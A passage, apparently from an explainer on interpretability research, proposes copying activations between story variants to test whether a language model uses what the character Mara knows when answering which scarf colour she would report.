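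A further intervention would test whether the model uses what Mara knows. Researchers could copy activations from the sentence "Mara, his neighbour, knows this" into the story in which she does not know, much as Prakash and colleagues did with the sentence about what Bob could observe. If the model uses this information, its answer about the colour Mara would give for Finch's scarf should change from blue to red, while its other answers stay the same. If every answer stayed the same, the model would not be getting its information about her ignorance from those activations. Researchers would then have to test other activations or consider that the model kept the names apart for a reason other than her ignorance.
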